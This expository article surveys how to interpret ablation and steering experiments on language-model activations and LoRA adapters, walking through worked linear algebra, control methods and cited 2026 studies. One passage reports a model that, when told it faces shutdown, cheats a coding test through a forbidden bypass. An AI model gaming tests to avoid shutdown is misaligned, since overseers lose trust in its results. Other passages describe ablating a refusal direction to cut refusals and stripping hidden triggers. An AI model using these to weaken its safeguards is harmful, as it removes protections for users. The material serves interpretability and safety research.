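# Causal interpretation of ablation and steering experiments on model activations and adapters

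## What do researchers do when they ablate or steer, and what do they claim from it?

In an ablation, a researcher removes part of what a language model has computed partway through processing a text and measures how the model's behaviour changes. In steering, the researcher adds to what the model has computed instead. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a model does by what happens inside it, use both methods to argue that a behaviour depends on a particular piece of internal information. For example, they might argue that a model declines harmful requests because of one signal at one layer. They also ablate and steer adapters, which are small trained additions that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed.

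Ablation and steering take a few lines of linear algebra, but the results are harder to interpret because the same measured change in behaviour is compatible with claims of very different strength.

### Activations and directions

The usual kind of language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Each layer computes an output and adds it to the incoming vector, and the running sum is the residual stream. Prasanth K's *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) studies Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers and a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide.

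A direction is a unit vector u in the same space. The reading of an activation h along u is the dot product h·u, a single number that gives the extent of h along u. Several directions span a subspace. Most of this work assumes that concepts correspond to directions, so that for a well-chosen u the reading would be higher when a text is favourable, for example, and lower when it is hostile.

Researchers estimate u in several ways. The simplest is a difference of means, which is the mean activation over texts that have some property minus the mean over texts that lack it. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, built eight emotion directions this way in two small Qwen models from 7,417 labelled texts, subtracting the average of the other seven emotions' means from each emotion's own mean. Researchers also train linear probes, which are classifiers that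 predict a label from activations, and use a probe's weight vector as the direction. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a collection of activations varies most, need no labels.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes an SAE that computes features f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and rebuilds the activation h as ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. Each column of W_dec is a direction. Singular vectors are also directions, but they come from weights rather than activations. Any matrix is a sum of terms σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ, where vⱼ is a direction in the input, uⱼ is a direction in the output and σⱼ is a positive strength.

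A set of directions from any of these sources is, loosely speaking, a learned basis. The SAE dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B that Prasanth K used hold 16,384 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions. These directions cannot all be perpendicular, so removing one changes the readings along others. None of the procedures that produce the directions involves changing an activation and observing the effect.

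### Removing, adding and replacing

For an activation h = (2, 1) and a direction u = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

Ablation subtracts the part of h that lies along u:

h' = h − (h·u)u = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

After the ablation, the component of h along u is zero and the part perpendicular to u is unchanged. Both coordinates of h changed, although the researcher removed only one component, because a direction need not line up with a single neuron.

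To ablate a subspace, researchers stack perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of a matrix U and compute h' = (I − UUᵀ)h. With u as the only column, h' is (0.8, −0.6) again. Adding a second column (−0.8, 0.6) makes U span the whole plane, so h' = (0, 0). The columns must be perpendicular. With u and (1, 0), which also span the plane, the formula gives (−1.2, −0.6) instead of zero because it subtracts the overlap between the two directions twice. Khan and colleagues therefore computed a perpendicular basis for their emotion directions before removing them. Since the eight contrasts sum to zero, that basis has at most seven columns.

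Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation, giving h' = h + αv. With v = u and α = 3, h' = (3.8, 3.4) and the reading rises from 2 to 5. The size of α is meaningful only relative to the length of h, which is about 2.24 here, so this push is larger than the activation itself. The relative size of the push varies widely between studies. Khan and colleagues added 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the activation's length. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), Che and Li re-examined published experiments in which Javier Ferrando and colleagues had added about twice the activation's length.

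Activation patching replaces an activation, or part of one, with its value from a run on another input. Suppose the other run has h̃ = (5, 0), whose reading along u is 3. Patching the whole activation gives (5, 0). Patching only the direction gives

h' = h + (h̃·u − h·u)u = (2, 1) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8),

which has the other run's reading and keeps everything else from the original. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced this one-dimensional variant as directional activation patching. For whole-activation patching, Cirillo and colleagues offer an example from outside language, a vision transformer that classifies pictures of sounds. They ran it on rain, but inserted the output of the first feed-forward module from a run on a vacuum cleaner. The raw score for "vacuum cleaner" went from 0.002 to 7.753 and the prediction flipped.

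### What changes when the object is an adapter

The commonest adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), changes a frozen weight matrix W₀ into W₀ + ΔW, where

ΔW = (α/r)BA.

Here A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is small, so ΔW has rank at most r. The α in this formula is a fixed scaling constant, unrelated to steering strength. *DT-LoRA* (2026) gives the number of trained parameters as r(d_in + d_out). A rank-4 update to a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix therefore has 28,672 trained parameters, compared with 12.8 million in the full matrix.

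For an input x, the layer's output becomes W₀x + ΔWx, so the adapter adds one vector. Let r = 1, α = 2, B = (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ and A = (1, −1). On x = (3, 1), Ax = 2 and the adapter adds 2 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), which is the same as steering along u with strength 4. On x = (1, 1), it adds nothing. A rank-one adapter therefore steers with a strength that depends on the input. Trained adapters can come close to this; in most of the tasks in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the vectors that the LoRA added at different tokens lay almost along one line.

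One can also remove a direction from the matrix itself, by replacing W with (I − uuᵀ)W. Its output is then

(I − uuᵀ)Wx = Wx − (u·Wx)u,

the old output minus one additive term. Singular vectors split the update into such terms from the start: ΔWx = Σⱼ σⱼ(vⱼ·x)uⱼ, and setting one σⱼ to zero deletes one of them. The formula also has a consequence on the input side, which *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) exploits: an input perpendicular to every vⱼ gets no response from the adapter at all. (The factors B and A are not themselves unique, a complication that matters once one tries to assign meaning to parts of an adapter.)

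Editing the matrix and ablating the activation are different experiments, because the residual stream is a sum over many contributors. Suppose the original model contributes 2 along u and the adapter contributes 4, for a total of 6. Ablating u in the activation reduces the total to 0, while removing u from ΔW reduces it to 2. If the behaviour survives the matrix edit but not the ablation, the original model's contribution may have been enough to sustain it. The matrix edit also assumes that the matrix's output goes straight into the residual stream. The matrices that do this in a transformer are the attention output matrix and the last matrix of each feed-forward block, which *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) calls "residual writers".

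To isolate an adapter's share, Prasanth K runs the model with and without it and equates the difference with BAx. This is correct, up to the scaling constant, for a single matrix with a fixed input. When there are adapters in many layers, an early change alters the input to every later layer, so the difference also includes the original model's response to that change. For the rank-4 adapter on Gemma-2-9B, the average length of the difference grew from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38, and some of that growth is presumably due to this response.

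### Six claims, from weak to strong

Researchers draw conclusions of at least six strengths from these operations.

- The direction is readable. Readings along u predict the concept on inputs that played no part in finding u.
- It is a control handle. Changing the reading changes the behaviour in a predictable way. If the change produces the behaviour outright in the contexts tested, the direction is sufficient for it there.
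- It contributes to the behaviour. On ordinary inputs, the reading that the direction already has makes some difference to the outcome, beyond the general damage of disturbing an activation.
- It is necessary. The behaviour fails without it, and nothing else in the model makes up the loss.
- It is the variable the model itself uses. The model's own computation sets the reading according to the concept, later layers respond to it, and differences of ordinary size in the reading produce the ordinary difference in behaviour.
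- It is the only such variable. No other direction, subspace or component, within some stated class of candidates, meets the same conditions.

The order reflects how many rival explanations one has to exclude, but a direction can pass a demanding test and still fail one that looks milder. Che and Li order four claims similarly (association, control, sufficiency, use) and report a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates known from unknown entities. Copying the direction's value from one prompt into another carried over 0.89 of the natural difference in how often the model declines to answer, while removing the direction eliminated 0.07 of that difference.

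Khan and colleagues could predict whether a tweet was positive or negative from the readings along their eight emotion directions, with 88.66% accuracy in the smaller Qwen model and 90.70% in the larger. Removing the emotion subspace reduced the models' own sentiment classification accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random subspaces matched for the size of the disturbance. The activations therefore contain sentiment information, but there is only slight evidence that the models' answers draw on it. Khan and colleagues decline to infer a specifically emotional mechanism, since the emotion directions may overlap with ordinary sentiment.

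Refusal is a fuller example, in which the evidence supports some causal claims but not others. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, a 2026 paper on stripping hidden triggers out of models, tests a refusal direction in two models of about four billion parameters. It reports that in the Gemma model, adding the direction raised refusal from 1.6% to 34.4% on harmful requests that the model had previously answered, against at most 9.4% for the control interventions, so the direction can be used to steer refusal. Ablating the direction lowered refusal from 95.3% to 48.4%, a larger drop than any control produced, so the direction also contributes to refusal. But the model still refused about half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the direction is necessary. Ablating three other directions while leaving the first intact lowered refusal to 26.6%. Because this ablation removed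 three directions rather than one, it doesn't show how they rank against the first, but it does show that the first is not the only direction that contributes to refusal.

In the vacuum-cleaner experiment, patching any one of the first three feed-forward modules was enough to flip the prediction. Cirillo and colleagues call these early layers causally responsible, which is correct if "responsible" means sufficient, but no single one of them can be *the* cause.

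### Controlling a concept and representing it

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of these gaps. It uses a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. From lowest to highest, the rungs are association (whether A goes with B), intervention (whether changing A changes B), and the counterfactual (whether, for a particular input, B would have been different had A been different). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next.

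Their case study on steering starts from a vector v that reliably pushes a model toward refusal or politeness, from which a researcher concludes that the model "represents honesty" or "has a refusal variable". What the experiment establishes is that

p(y | do(h := h + αv)) varies with α.

When the experimenter sets the activation to h + αv, the distribution over outputs y depends on α. The researcher wants to show that v corresponds to an internal variable through which the model computes y for that concept. Joshi and colleagues list ways that y could depend on α even if v does not correspond to such a variable. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, or the vector may act through a shortcut that the model's ordinary computation does not use.

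Ferrando and colleagues found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B-IT that tends to be active on entities the model knows nothing about. Steering with it at the published strength raised the rate at which the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Che and Li then set the feature, only at the last token of the entity's name, to a value near the top of its range on ordinary text. The rate rose by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Setting it to the far higher value that steering reaches, at the same token, raised the rate by 12 points. The 1.5-point rise should be compared with this 12-point rise, because the 46-point rise from steering also came from editing more tokens. The feature therefore helps identify entities the model doesn't know, and steering with it can make the model decline more often, but at values the model actually produces, it has very little effect at that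 token.

To close the gap, Joshi and colleagues want evidence that v is stable and reusable. It should work on inputs of a different kind and affect little besides the intended concept. Ideally, interventions on v should also combine properly with the model's other computations. Gathering this evidence requires nothing unusual, but it takes much more work than producing a steering curve.

Researchers also often call a set of components "the mechanism" when patching them changes behaviour, but other pathways may produce the same change, so the patched components may be sufficient without being necessary. Similarly, when an SAE reconstructs activations accurately from few features, researchers often call those features "the model's concepts", but many different dictionaries can achieve about the same accuracy and sparsity.

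Joshi and colleagues' treatment of necessity is more debatable. They class necessity as counterfactual and hold that establishing it requires a structural model stating what stays fixed, which patching alone does not provide. But a trained network is a known function, so anyone can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see the output, which is not possible with patients or economies. The rerun establishes whether this output would have differed under this edit, but not whether the edit removed the whole concept and nothing else, which seems to be the real difficulty. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open problem when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

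They also tried to measure how often papers overreach. Across 50 papers and 186 claims, 53.5% of claims used wording that can imply a higher rung than the method reaches, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. The exact figure deserves little weight, though even the lowest estimate is about a third of claims. Language models did the coding, and the rate ranged from 34% to 66% across eight of them under standard conditions. The coding scheme also puts the verb "encodes" on the top rung, whereas the authors' own checklist for practitioners puts it on the bottom one.

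In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) make the complementary complaint that researchers report a successful intervention without stating the assumptions that connect it to a mechanism. For patching, one assumption is that the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel pathway. For probing followed by ablation, one is that the ablation removes all of the concept. None of the ten papers they audited had a section setting out such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Their larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

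Some researchers think these requirements are too demanding. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability work by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. On this view, if steering makes a model safer, it may not matter whether the vector is "really" a variable. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only to the extent that it rules out internal explanations under which the model would pass the proxy but fail the real goal. The pragmatic view seems right for someone who wants a way to control a model and will test it wherever it is used. It is not enough when the experiment is supposed to show what a model or an adapter will do on untested inputs.

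### Relative to what?

Each of the six claims is incomplete until one adds a set of inputs, an outcome measure and a comparison.

Results can differ even between similar datasets. Khan and colleagues found excess losses on tweets that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With the same models and emotion directions, the excess on sentences from film reviews fell to 0.66 and 0.57 points and was not significant after correction. The inputs also limit how precisely researchers can name a direction. If the honest texts in a sample are also the formal ones, no experiment on that sample can distinguish an honesty direction from a formality direction.

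Whether an experiment shows an effect can depend on the outcome measure. Khan and colleagues measured steering by the gap between the log-probabilities of the words "positive" and "negative", and ablation mainly by accuracy. Steering can change that gap on every input without changing any of the model's answers or its accuracy.

Ablating a direction always replaces its reading with some other value. Suppose the average reading along u over ordinary text is 1.5, and h = (2, 1) has a reading of 2. Zero ablation changes the reading from 2 to 0. Mean ablation changes it by only 0.5, to the average, and gives (1.7, 0.6). Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on there being any reading at all, and may put the model in a state it never otherwise enters. Mean ablation tests whether the model depends on how this input's reading differs from the average. The effect also depends on how many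 layers and positions are edited. Che and Li fitted a refusal direction and set its reading to zero at one layer and one token, which lowered refusal by 5 points. Ablating the same direction at every layer and position lowered it by 45 points.

Papers also use terms differently. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features "necessary" if suppressing it makes reasoning worse, and explicitly limits the term to the inputs evaluated. This definition is reasonable, but it matches what the list above calls contribution. Readers who see "necessary" in an abstract therefore have to check whether the experiment tested necessity or contribution.

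## What does it show when steering along a direction changes behaviour?

When steering along a direction changes a behaviour, adding that vector is sufficient to cause the change on the prompts tested, at that layer and strength. The model may not ordinarily use that direction to produce the behaviour, because an added vector can change behaviour in several other ways.

### What else the added vector might do

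Steering may push the activation outside the range the model normally produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. There are only countably many prompts, so they yield only countably many activations at a given layer, and almost every point in a continuous space lies outside any given countable set. It is harder to show that the result holds for a difference-of-means vector, which comes from the model itself. They treat the squared distance between a steered activation and a given prompt's activation as a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero, so finding one choice of weights that makes the distance positive is enough to rule out the first case.

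The theorem is less damaging to steering experiments than it sounds, because it also applies to pushes too small to change any output. The distance between the steered activation and ordinary ones matters more, as does how later layers respond there. For example, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), activations for questions such as which day comes four days after Monday lie near a curved surface. Pushing in a straight line leaves the surface and gives output probabilities far from those of ordinary questions, while moving along the surface keeps the probabilities close to ordinary ones.

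Steering also bypasses whatever computation would normally set the activation's value along the direction. Later layers may respond to values that earlier layers never produce, as with the unknown-entity feature that Che and Li re-examined, or the effect may depend on a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate.

Finally, the vector may simply disturb the model. Many steering experiments score the probability a model gives to one of two answers. A badly disturbed model may drift towards giving each answer a probability of 50%, which makes any behaviour that started below 50% appear to increase.

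### Random directions of equal length

The most common control replaces the steering vector with a random vector of the same length. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used the principal component that best separates English from Chinese text in Qwen 3.5-2B and added it at layer 18. The share of Chinese characters in the output rose from almost zero to 0.994, compared with 0.027 with a random vector. Steering from Chinese to English reduced the share from 0.890 to 0.001, while the random vector reduced it only to 0.866.

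If random vectors of the same length don't switch the language, we can rule out the possibility that any push of that length would. However, random directions are a weak control because they are almost perpendicular to the direction being tested. In a residual stream with 5,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one has a standard deviation of about 1/√5000, or 0.014. Vectors of the same length can also disturb the model by different amounts. If later layers are insensitive to most directions, a random vector may have little effect, while a vector estimated from real text lies along directions to which the model is sensitive.

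The strength of the steering also matters. Srivastav measured it in units of the average difference between the two languages' readings, and got the 0.994 result at five units. In the same model, steering from Spanish to Chinese at layer 20 gave complete control at one unit, which is better evidence that language differences of ordinary size affect the output.

### Directions from shuffled labels

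Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a widely used method for making steering vectors, starts from pairs of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The researcher computes the difference dᵢ between the two activations for each pair i, then averages these differences to get the steering vector. To make a control, the researcher randomly chooses whether to flip the sign of each dᵢ, averages again and rescales the result. The control uses the same texts, layer and arithmetic, but the labels no longer match the activations. If the steering vector changes the behaviour more than the control does, the effect did not come merely from averaging differences between texts of this kind.

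Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, found that the shuffled vectors can retain much of the direction that shuffling is supposed to destroy. They tested a CAA vector against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. Of 320 shuffled vectors, 25.3% had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. To see why, let u be the real direction and n the number of pairs. The part of the shuffled average that lies along u has a standard deviation of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs, and the whole shuffled average has a length of about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. Dividing one by the other cancels √n, so the cosine has a standard deviation of about

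A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖).

Collecting more pairs does not reduce it. In this experiment A was 0.606, and the measured standard deviation was 0.577.

If every pair differed in exactly the same direction, A would be 1 and every shuffled vector, once rescaled, would be the real vector or its negative. About half the controls would then match the real vector. The control is therefore hardest to beat when the direction is most consistent across pairs, and failing to beat it is weak evidence against a claim. The vector that Luo and colleagues tested raised the model's score for the intended answer, relative to the other option, by 4.23. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors raised it more, so the real vector missed the strict threshold they had set in advance. Those four had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real vector, so they were hardly distinct alternatives to it.

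### Random directions matched on disruption

Luo and colleagues also controlled for disturbance more directly. On unrelated prompts they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far the steered model's predictions depart from the unsteered model's. They then scaled every vector until this disruption was about equal. For a small push of strength c along v, the disruption κ and the change in a behaviour score s are approximately

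κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv and Δs ≈ c(v·∇s),

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to pushes in each direction, and ∇s is the direction in which s rises fastest. Eliminating c gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv).

When κ is fixed, directions differ only in how much they change the behaviour relative to how much they change everything else. Directions matched on length can still differ in vᵀFv.

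At equal disruption, 320 random directions raised the score by an average of 1.12, or 26.5% of the sycophancy direction's effect of 4.23, and none equalled that effect. Disruption therefore does not explain the whole effect, but it may well explain part of it, so 4.23 would overstate what the sycophancy direction itself contributes. The control cannot rule out damage confined to the target prompts, because researchers measure disruption on other text.

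### Reversing the sign and varying the strength

If steering only caused general damage, there would be no particular reason for its effect to reverse when the vector is reversed. Luo and colleagues' vector changed the score by +4.23 and its exact negative changed it by −3.90, so damage alone does not explain the effect. But reversal is not enough to show that a direction is special. For small pushes, the change in score Δs is proportional to the steering coefficient c, so any direction not perpendicular to ∇s, including most random ones, gives a smooth curve that changes sign with c. A special direction must also give a steeper slope than the control directions do.

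Reversal also doesn't show that the researcher has named the direction correctly. Luo and colleagues tested their vectors on two models with two scoring methods, using 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering improved the score when the user was wrong. In three, it also worsened the score when the user was right, which looks more like a tendency to contradict the user than a preference for the truth. A researcher who tested only mistaken users would have missed this. The result also depended on the outcome measure. Qwen3-14B passed on one of the automatic scores, but when three people rated freely written answers, only DeepSeek-V2-Lite passed.

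A dose-response curve is most useful when the researcher also measures something that ought not to change. Srivastav gave Qwen 3.5-2B 200 science questions while steering from English to Chinese:

| Condition | Responses with Chinese reasoning | Valid answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
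| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering looks best if we consider only the language measure. Under moderate steering, 92.5% of the model's valid answers were correct, so most of the loss in accuracy came from badly formatted answers rather than wrong ones. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this kind of decline by assuming that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from ordinary ones. The table is consistent with that assumption but can't establish the cause.

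### A study with three kinds of control

In *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026), Raj ran the first three controls together on a larger scale, using four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and "survival instinct". The behaviour score is the probability the model assigns to the answer that shows the behaviour, out of two options. Raj chose the layer on validation data, then the strength with the largest gain for which accuracy on three standard benchmarks stayed within a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, allowing for sampling error. Raj then froze the settings, which gave 109 distinct interventions.

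The mean gain on new questions was 0.124 (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144), almost the same as the 0.125 on validation data. For each intervention, Raj drew 20 random directions of equal length and 20 label-shuffled directions. Raj also tested random directions matched on KL divergence over 48 prompts about the other six behaviours, and this matching succeeded in 94.7% of attempts. All three kinds of control had average gains near zero, between −0.011 and 0.014 in every model.

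These averages can hide strong effects. In each family a direction and its negative are equally likely, so if the two have opposite effects, the family averages zero however strong its members are. The spread of the controls is a better comparison. CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length controls in 96% of interventions, of the disruption-matched controls in 84% and of the shuffled controls in 72.5%. Chance would give less than 10%. The shuffled controls were the hardest to exceed, as expected from Luo and colleagues' analysis, and in Llama 3.1 8B the CAA vector exceeded their 97.5th percentile in only 53% of cases. The two studies do not really conflict here, because Luo and colleagues' vector beat 316 of 320 shuffled vectors and would have counted as a success by Raj's measure.

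Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions but cautions that this does not make any of them the unique mechanism for its behaviour. Luo and colleagues' data support this caution. At equal disruption, vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%, so many different vectors would pass the same controls.

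The effects were also narrower than the headline gain suggests. At the 3-point limit, 72.7% of the interventions that Raj selected still met both the behaviour and the benchmark criteria on new data, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the protected benchmarks, fell by 10.24 points on average. When the models wrote free answers, sycophancy fell or rose according to the vector's sign. Hallucination, scored from 0 to 4, rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in *either* direction, which suggests that steering disturbed the models rather than controlling hallucination. The vectors are sufficient to shift multiple-choice answers, but they do not control every behaviour in free answers.

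### When controls remove the claim

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied how models keep facts about different contexts apart. In a typical text, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. They computed a difference-of-means direction between the two contexts in Qwen2.5-3B and added it at layer 34. The model's answer switched to the other context's colour 48% of the time.

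The steering vector's rate of 48% was not distinguishable from that of a random direction, since 20 random directions of equal length gave rates between 16% and 58%, with a mean of 40%. A single random direction would have been a poor control. Three draws at one layer gave rates from 2% to 57%, so a researcher who drew only once could have concluded either that the steering vector beat a random direction or that it did not. Steele and colleagues also used the best strength for each random direction, chosen from the same grid as for the steering vector, which is fair and presumably raised the random directions' rates. Raj tested random directions only at the layer that suited CAA, which was less generous to them.

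Steele and colleagues then used distributed alignment search, which keeps the model frozen and trains a subspace so that patching it from another prompt makes the model give that prompt's answer. On held-out items, patching a trained one-dimensional subspace switched the answer 88.3% of the time, two dimensions 96.7% and four dimensions 100%. Patching the difference-of-means direction switched it 58.3% of the time, the same as a random direction.

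So the hand-built vector's failure was not evidence that the model lacks such a variable at that layer. The trained subspace shows that a few dimensions are enough to control the answer. But because training searched for whatever changes the answer, the subspace's success is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses those dimensions.

Selecting the features that steer best can also make learned features look better than they are. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the part of the activation that affects a model's output scores, then steered with the learned features. They gave random dictionaries the same selection budget, because the best of many random directions may steer quite well. This is especially likely when there are few possible outputs. For example, a choice among six emotion labels depends on only five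 independent score differences, and a large random dictionary will contain directions close to any direction in that five-dimensional space.

The results were mixed. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned features beat the strongest control on emotion labels by 7.73% of the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence (interval 4.37% to 11.18%). In a model trained to play the card game Goofspiel, learned features did worse than the best random control. In two tests on generating text with a given sentiment, the difference between learned and random features was compatible with zero. Without the random dictionaries for comparison, a researcher could have credited all of these steering effects to the learned features.

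### Predicting a behaviour without controlling it

Steering along a direction can also fail to control a behaviour that the direction predicts well. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post by an independent researcher, reports a case in Gemma-2-2B, a chat model with no special training to cheat. In the prompt, the model has failed a coding test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can then try to solve the problem or use a forbidden bypass that fakes a pass.

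The researcher trained a linear probe that separated cheating from honest responses, then subtracted the probe's direction at layer 20 from every token while the model wrote new responses. Across three conditions, cheating changed by an average of 0 points according to one language model judge and −9 points according to another, with nearly all of the 9-point drop coming from a single condition. Steering along a different direction, the difference between mean activations on stories about authorized and unauthorized AI agents, could both raise and lower cheating. In one version of the scenario, the model cheated 65% of the time without steering, 20% with negative steering and 72% with positive steering. In most of the conditions tested, the cheating rates under negative and positive steering differed by 14 to 52 points.

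The evidence is fairly weak. The two judges agreed only moderately about what counted as cheating, and with 30 to 50 responses per condition, the experiment could have missed a 20-point effect in any single condition. The researcher attributes the contrast to the type of intervention, saying that addition worked and subtraction failed. That seems doubtful, because negative steering along the authorization direction is also a subtraction, and it worked. The two directions also came from different methods and different layers, and either difference could explain the contrast.

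How a steering direction was found matters because a probe's weights may not point the way activations move when the concept changes. Suppose an activation is h = (c + n, n), where c is the concept and n is unrelated noise. The probe w = (1, −1) recovers c exactly, since h·w = (c + n) − n = c. Its second weight only cancels the noise. When c rises by 1, the activation moves by (1, 0). If the behaviour depends only on the sum of the two coordinates, adding (1, 0) raises that sum by 1, but adding the probe's direction (1, −1) leaves both the sum and the behaviour unchanged.

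*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls w a filter and (1, 0) a pattern. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the pattern, up to scale. In real models, the two can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes and finds a median cosine of 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference of means has a median cosine of 0.99 with the pattern in both models, which is a good reason to steer with differences of means rather than probe weights.

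A model can represent something that has little bearing on the behaviour in question. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, examined a finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled. They computed a difference of means between the two situations at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, which gave a direction that distinguished the situations on new prompts. Then they steered along it while the model chose how much to bet. At every strength, the median change in the bet was zero. The mean change was slightly positive whether they steered towards settled losses or paper losses, so reversing the steering did not reverse the effect. Steering also barely changed the model's answers when they asked directly whether a loss was settled, so the direction may be a poor way to manipulate the concept itself, as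 well as betting.

Removing a direction may have no effect simply because the probe that found it is weak. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tests directions that predict when a model will abandon its answer under pressure from a user. In three models, the probes scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Removing the first two directions changed nothing, although the first predicted significantly better than chance. Removing the third reduced the rate of abandoned answers by 4.8 points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but a probe that predicts significantly better than chance may still be much too weak for us to expect its direction to control behaviour.

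A direction that predicts an error can even help reduce it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a small model at a stage of training when its answers are worse than chance. One direction marks the repeated-name cases associated with the error. Removing that direction made the model's answers worse, so it was not causing the error and may have been part of a correction.

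## What does it show when ablating a direction changes behaviour, or does not?

Steering can show that changing a direction changes a behaviour, but not that the model needs that direction. Researchers use ablation to test whether it does. Usually they find a direction with a probe, remove it and run the model on the task again. If performance falls sharply, they conclude that the model needs the information the probe found. If performance hardly changes, they conclude that the model doesn't need it. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the information, which it often fails to do.

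### Removing a direction without removing the information

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives an example with two coordinates. Let y be 0 or 1, and let the activation be h = (y, y). A probe that uses only the first coordinate has the direction (1, 0), and ablating that direction gives h' = (0, y). The original probe now gives the same output for every input. But a new probe trained on the ablated activations can recover y without error from the second coordinate.

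If the later layers read the ablated coordinate, performance collapses even though the activation still contains y. If they read the other coordinate, performance stays the same even though the model depends entirely on y. So a large drop doesn't show that the activation has lost y, and unchanged performance doesn't show that the model can do without y.

Exact copies are a special case, since a probe that weighted both coordinates equally would have the direction (1, 1)/√2, and removing that would leave (0, 0). Noise is a more realistic source of the problem. Take again the activation h = (c + n, n), with concept c and noise n, and the probe (1, −1) that recovers c exactly. Ablating the probe's direction gives

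h' = (n + c/2, n + c/2),

from which a new probe can still partly predict c. Ablating (1, 0), the direction in which the activation moves when c changes, gives (0, n), which contains nothing about c. So a probe can be perfect for reading a concept and still be the wrong thing to remove.

### The refit check

Jiang proposes training a fresh probe on the ablated activations before interpreting the change in behaviour. Jiang tested this on small models trained on three tasks whose correct output depends on all the input so far. In the parity task, the model outputs whether the binary string so far contains an odd number of ones. In the permutation task, each token rearranges three objects and the model outputs which of the six possible arrangements results. In the bracket task, it outputs the current nesting depth, up to 10. The models had four layers, with activations 128 numbers wide, and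 covered five architectures: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Jiang trained each with four random seeds.

Ablating the probe's direction left almost all the information in place. In the transformer's first layer on the bracket task, the original probe and a probe refitted after the ablation both had an accuracy of 1.000. In Mamba's last layer on parity, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the refitted probe's was 0.988. Over all tasks, architectures and seeds, 58 of 60 refitted probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. A probe for more than two classes has several directions, and refitted probes recovered their accuracy even when Jiang removed all of those directions.

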